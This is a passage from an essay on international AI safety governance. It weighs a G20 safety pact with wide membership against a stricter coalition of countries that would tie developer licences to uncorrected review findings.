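The dialogue could move closer to peer review without a treaty. The two governments could agree to tell each other when a developer has left a serious finding uncorrected for a fixed time, without revealing how its models work. This would be of little use unless they trusted each other's reviewers. Reviewers from both countries could start by testing the same openly available model and comparing their results, which they could do without revealing any secrets.

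### Wide membership or strict rules

Britain hopes to bring more countries in. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree on a safety "pact" with common AI standards at its November 2027 summit in Manchester, according to a Politico report relayed in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. He would need American and Chinese approval, and few people know what the pact would contain. A senior figure familiar with the talks described the approach as something like a coalition of the willing.

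That phrase is an awkward fit for a pact that everyone must approve. A group of willing countries can adopt strict rules because the unwilling stay out. If the United States and China must both consent, each can remove any rule that would bind it, much as opponents did when Switzerland tried to amend the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

Suppose that the world's ten leading AI developers each have ten serious faults, and that a body with all ten as members and no penalties gets 30% of the faults fixed, or 30 in total. A strict body that gets 80% of its members' faults fixed would need at least four members to do better, with 32. But this comparison treats every developer as equally dangerous. If the strict body's four members train weaker models and the two most advanced companies stay outside it, the wider body may well prevent more harm despite fixing fewer faults.

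Wide membership also gives reviewers access they would otherwise lack. A reviewer who can persuade Tarn but not compel it will at least know about the gap in its monitoring. If strict rules kept Tarn out, outsiders might not learn of the gap until it harmed someone.

Every developer could join a global review body to receive reviews and reports of accidents elsewhere, on condition that the body may disclose uncorrected findings to governments. A smaller group of countries could then agree to make licences depend on those findings. If the group included enough large customers, developers outside it would have a commercial reason to meet its standards.

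Rafael Grossi's objection to a two-tier system in nuclear safety is weaker when applied to AI. He was defending a convention whose members already shared the same obligations. AI has no such common regime to split, so adding a stricter tier would take little away from the first. Even if Tarn lost five markets and kept its home state's protection, the reviewers could still return the following year to check whether it had closed the gap.
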